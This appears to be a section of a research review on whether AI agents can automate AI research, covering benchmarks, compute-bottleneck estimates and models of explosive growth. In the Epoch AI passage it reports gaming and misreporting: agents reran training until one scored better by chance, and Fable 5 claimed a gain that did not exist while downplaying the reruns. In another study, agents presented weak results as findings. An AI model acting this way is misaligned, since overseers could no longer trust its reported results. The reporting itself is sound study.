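Agents can already finetune models when they have a fixed score to improve. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small base model and limited time to train it for a set of tests. *ImportAI 449* reports that the average score rose from 9.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent with Opus 4.6, about six months later. Versions finetuned by the base models' developers averaged 51.1 percent. On the narrower task of calling software functions, a model finetuned by an agent scored 89 percent, while the developer's version scored 67 percent.

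In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found post-training methods that reduced failures such as deception and flattery without making the models less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This is a clear case of AI improving the training of other models, although on this task benchmarks could show whether each attempt had worked.

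A-EVO-Lab describes a post-training system that detected when its development score was rising without any gain on an outside test, and changed what it searched for. An agent that detects this by itself could avoid some of the overoptimisation that people have had to watch for, but the system still needed the outside test to detect it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI set a harder task, which was to invent a method that works as well as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

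GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, or 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 claimed that its method brought an improvement, but Owen and Bye found none. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

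Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. In Burtsev's terms, misleading write-ups also lower χ, because people must check every result before they can use it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

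The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. Automated reviewers found many of the same faults the authors had found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

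Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the questions. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

These results are consistent with a feedback loop that works well where a program can score the work and poorly where someone must decide what to try. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A laboratory can therefore get a large speed-up from agents that would fail as independent researchers. The tests measure what agents can do alone, so they probably give a lower bound on k for a mixed team.

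### Experiments as a bottleneck

Even excellent AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in a company's ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually holds back research, however abundant the other becomes.

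Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment near the frontier needed ever more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a million AI researchers with the same number of experiments would progress no faster than the current staff.

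The two estimates have opposite implications. If thinking can replace compute, AIs doing research could set off an intelligence explosion as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, and Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that finds this possible. If it can't, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

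The data aren't enough to choose between them. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough for compute to become a bottleneck.

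Reinforcement-learning experiments give some support to each side. Khatri and colleagues could forecast the second half of a long run from the first, which saves compute. But some methods that looked good in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so choosing between methods took large experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to learn from small experiments changes the conditions for an intelligence explosion only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

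Limited training compute can also hold progress back when new algorithms work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing. They note that developers may have found large-scale algorithms only because compute kept growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

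### Automating more tasks and more sectors

Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI can replace human thinking in research, leaving aside experiments and training compute, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For AI to do so, models must both take over more research tasks and do more work per unit of compute. If they automate half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and his formula caps research output at about six times its original level even with unlimited AI labour. If they automate 90 percent, the cap is about 370 times the original level. But if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so output per task falls.

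Growth accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95 percent intervals (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52) include values below 1. When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49 percent of the draws produced self-sustaining acceleration. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. As in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, whether growth accelerates depends mainly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed differ tenfold.

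Feedback could also come from outside AI software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. For example, better software might help design better chips, which would allow more AI research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

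In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity, or unlimited growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this result as long as automation spread quickly enough. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates about a 50 percent chance that software alone would sustain acceleration, compared with 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for growth in chip production.

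The loops through chips address the shortage of compute directly, but they take longer because companies must build factories, power supplies and data centres. Burtsev's model includes a similar effect among developers. If each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 alone and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two, the group's number is 1.1. Each laboratory would then find its own feedback too weak to sustain itself, even though the industry as a whole was accelerating.
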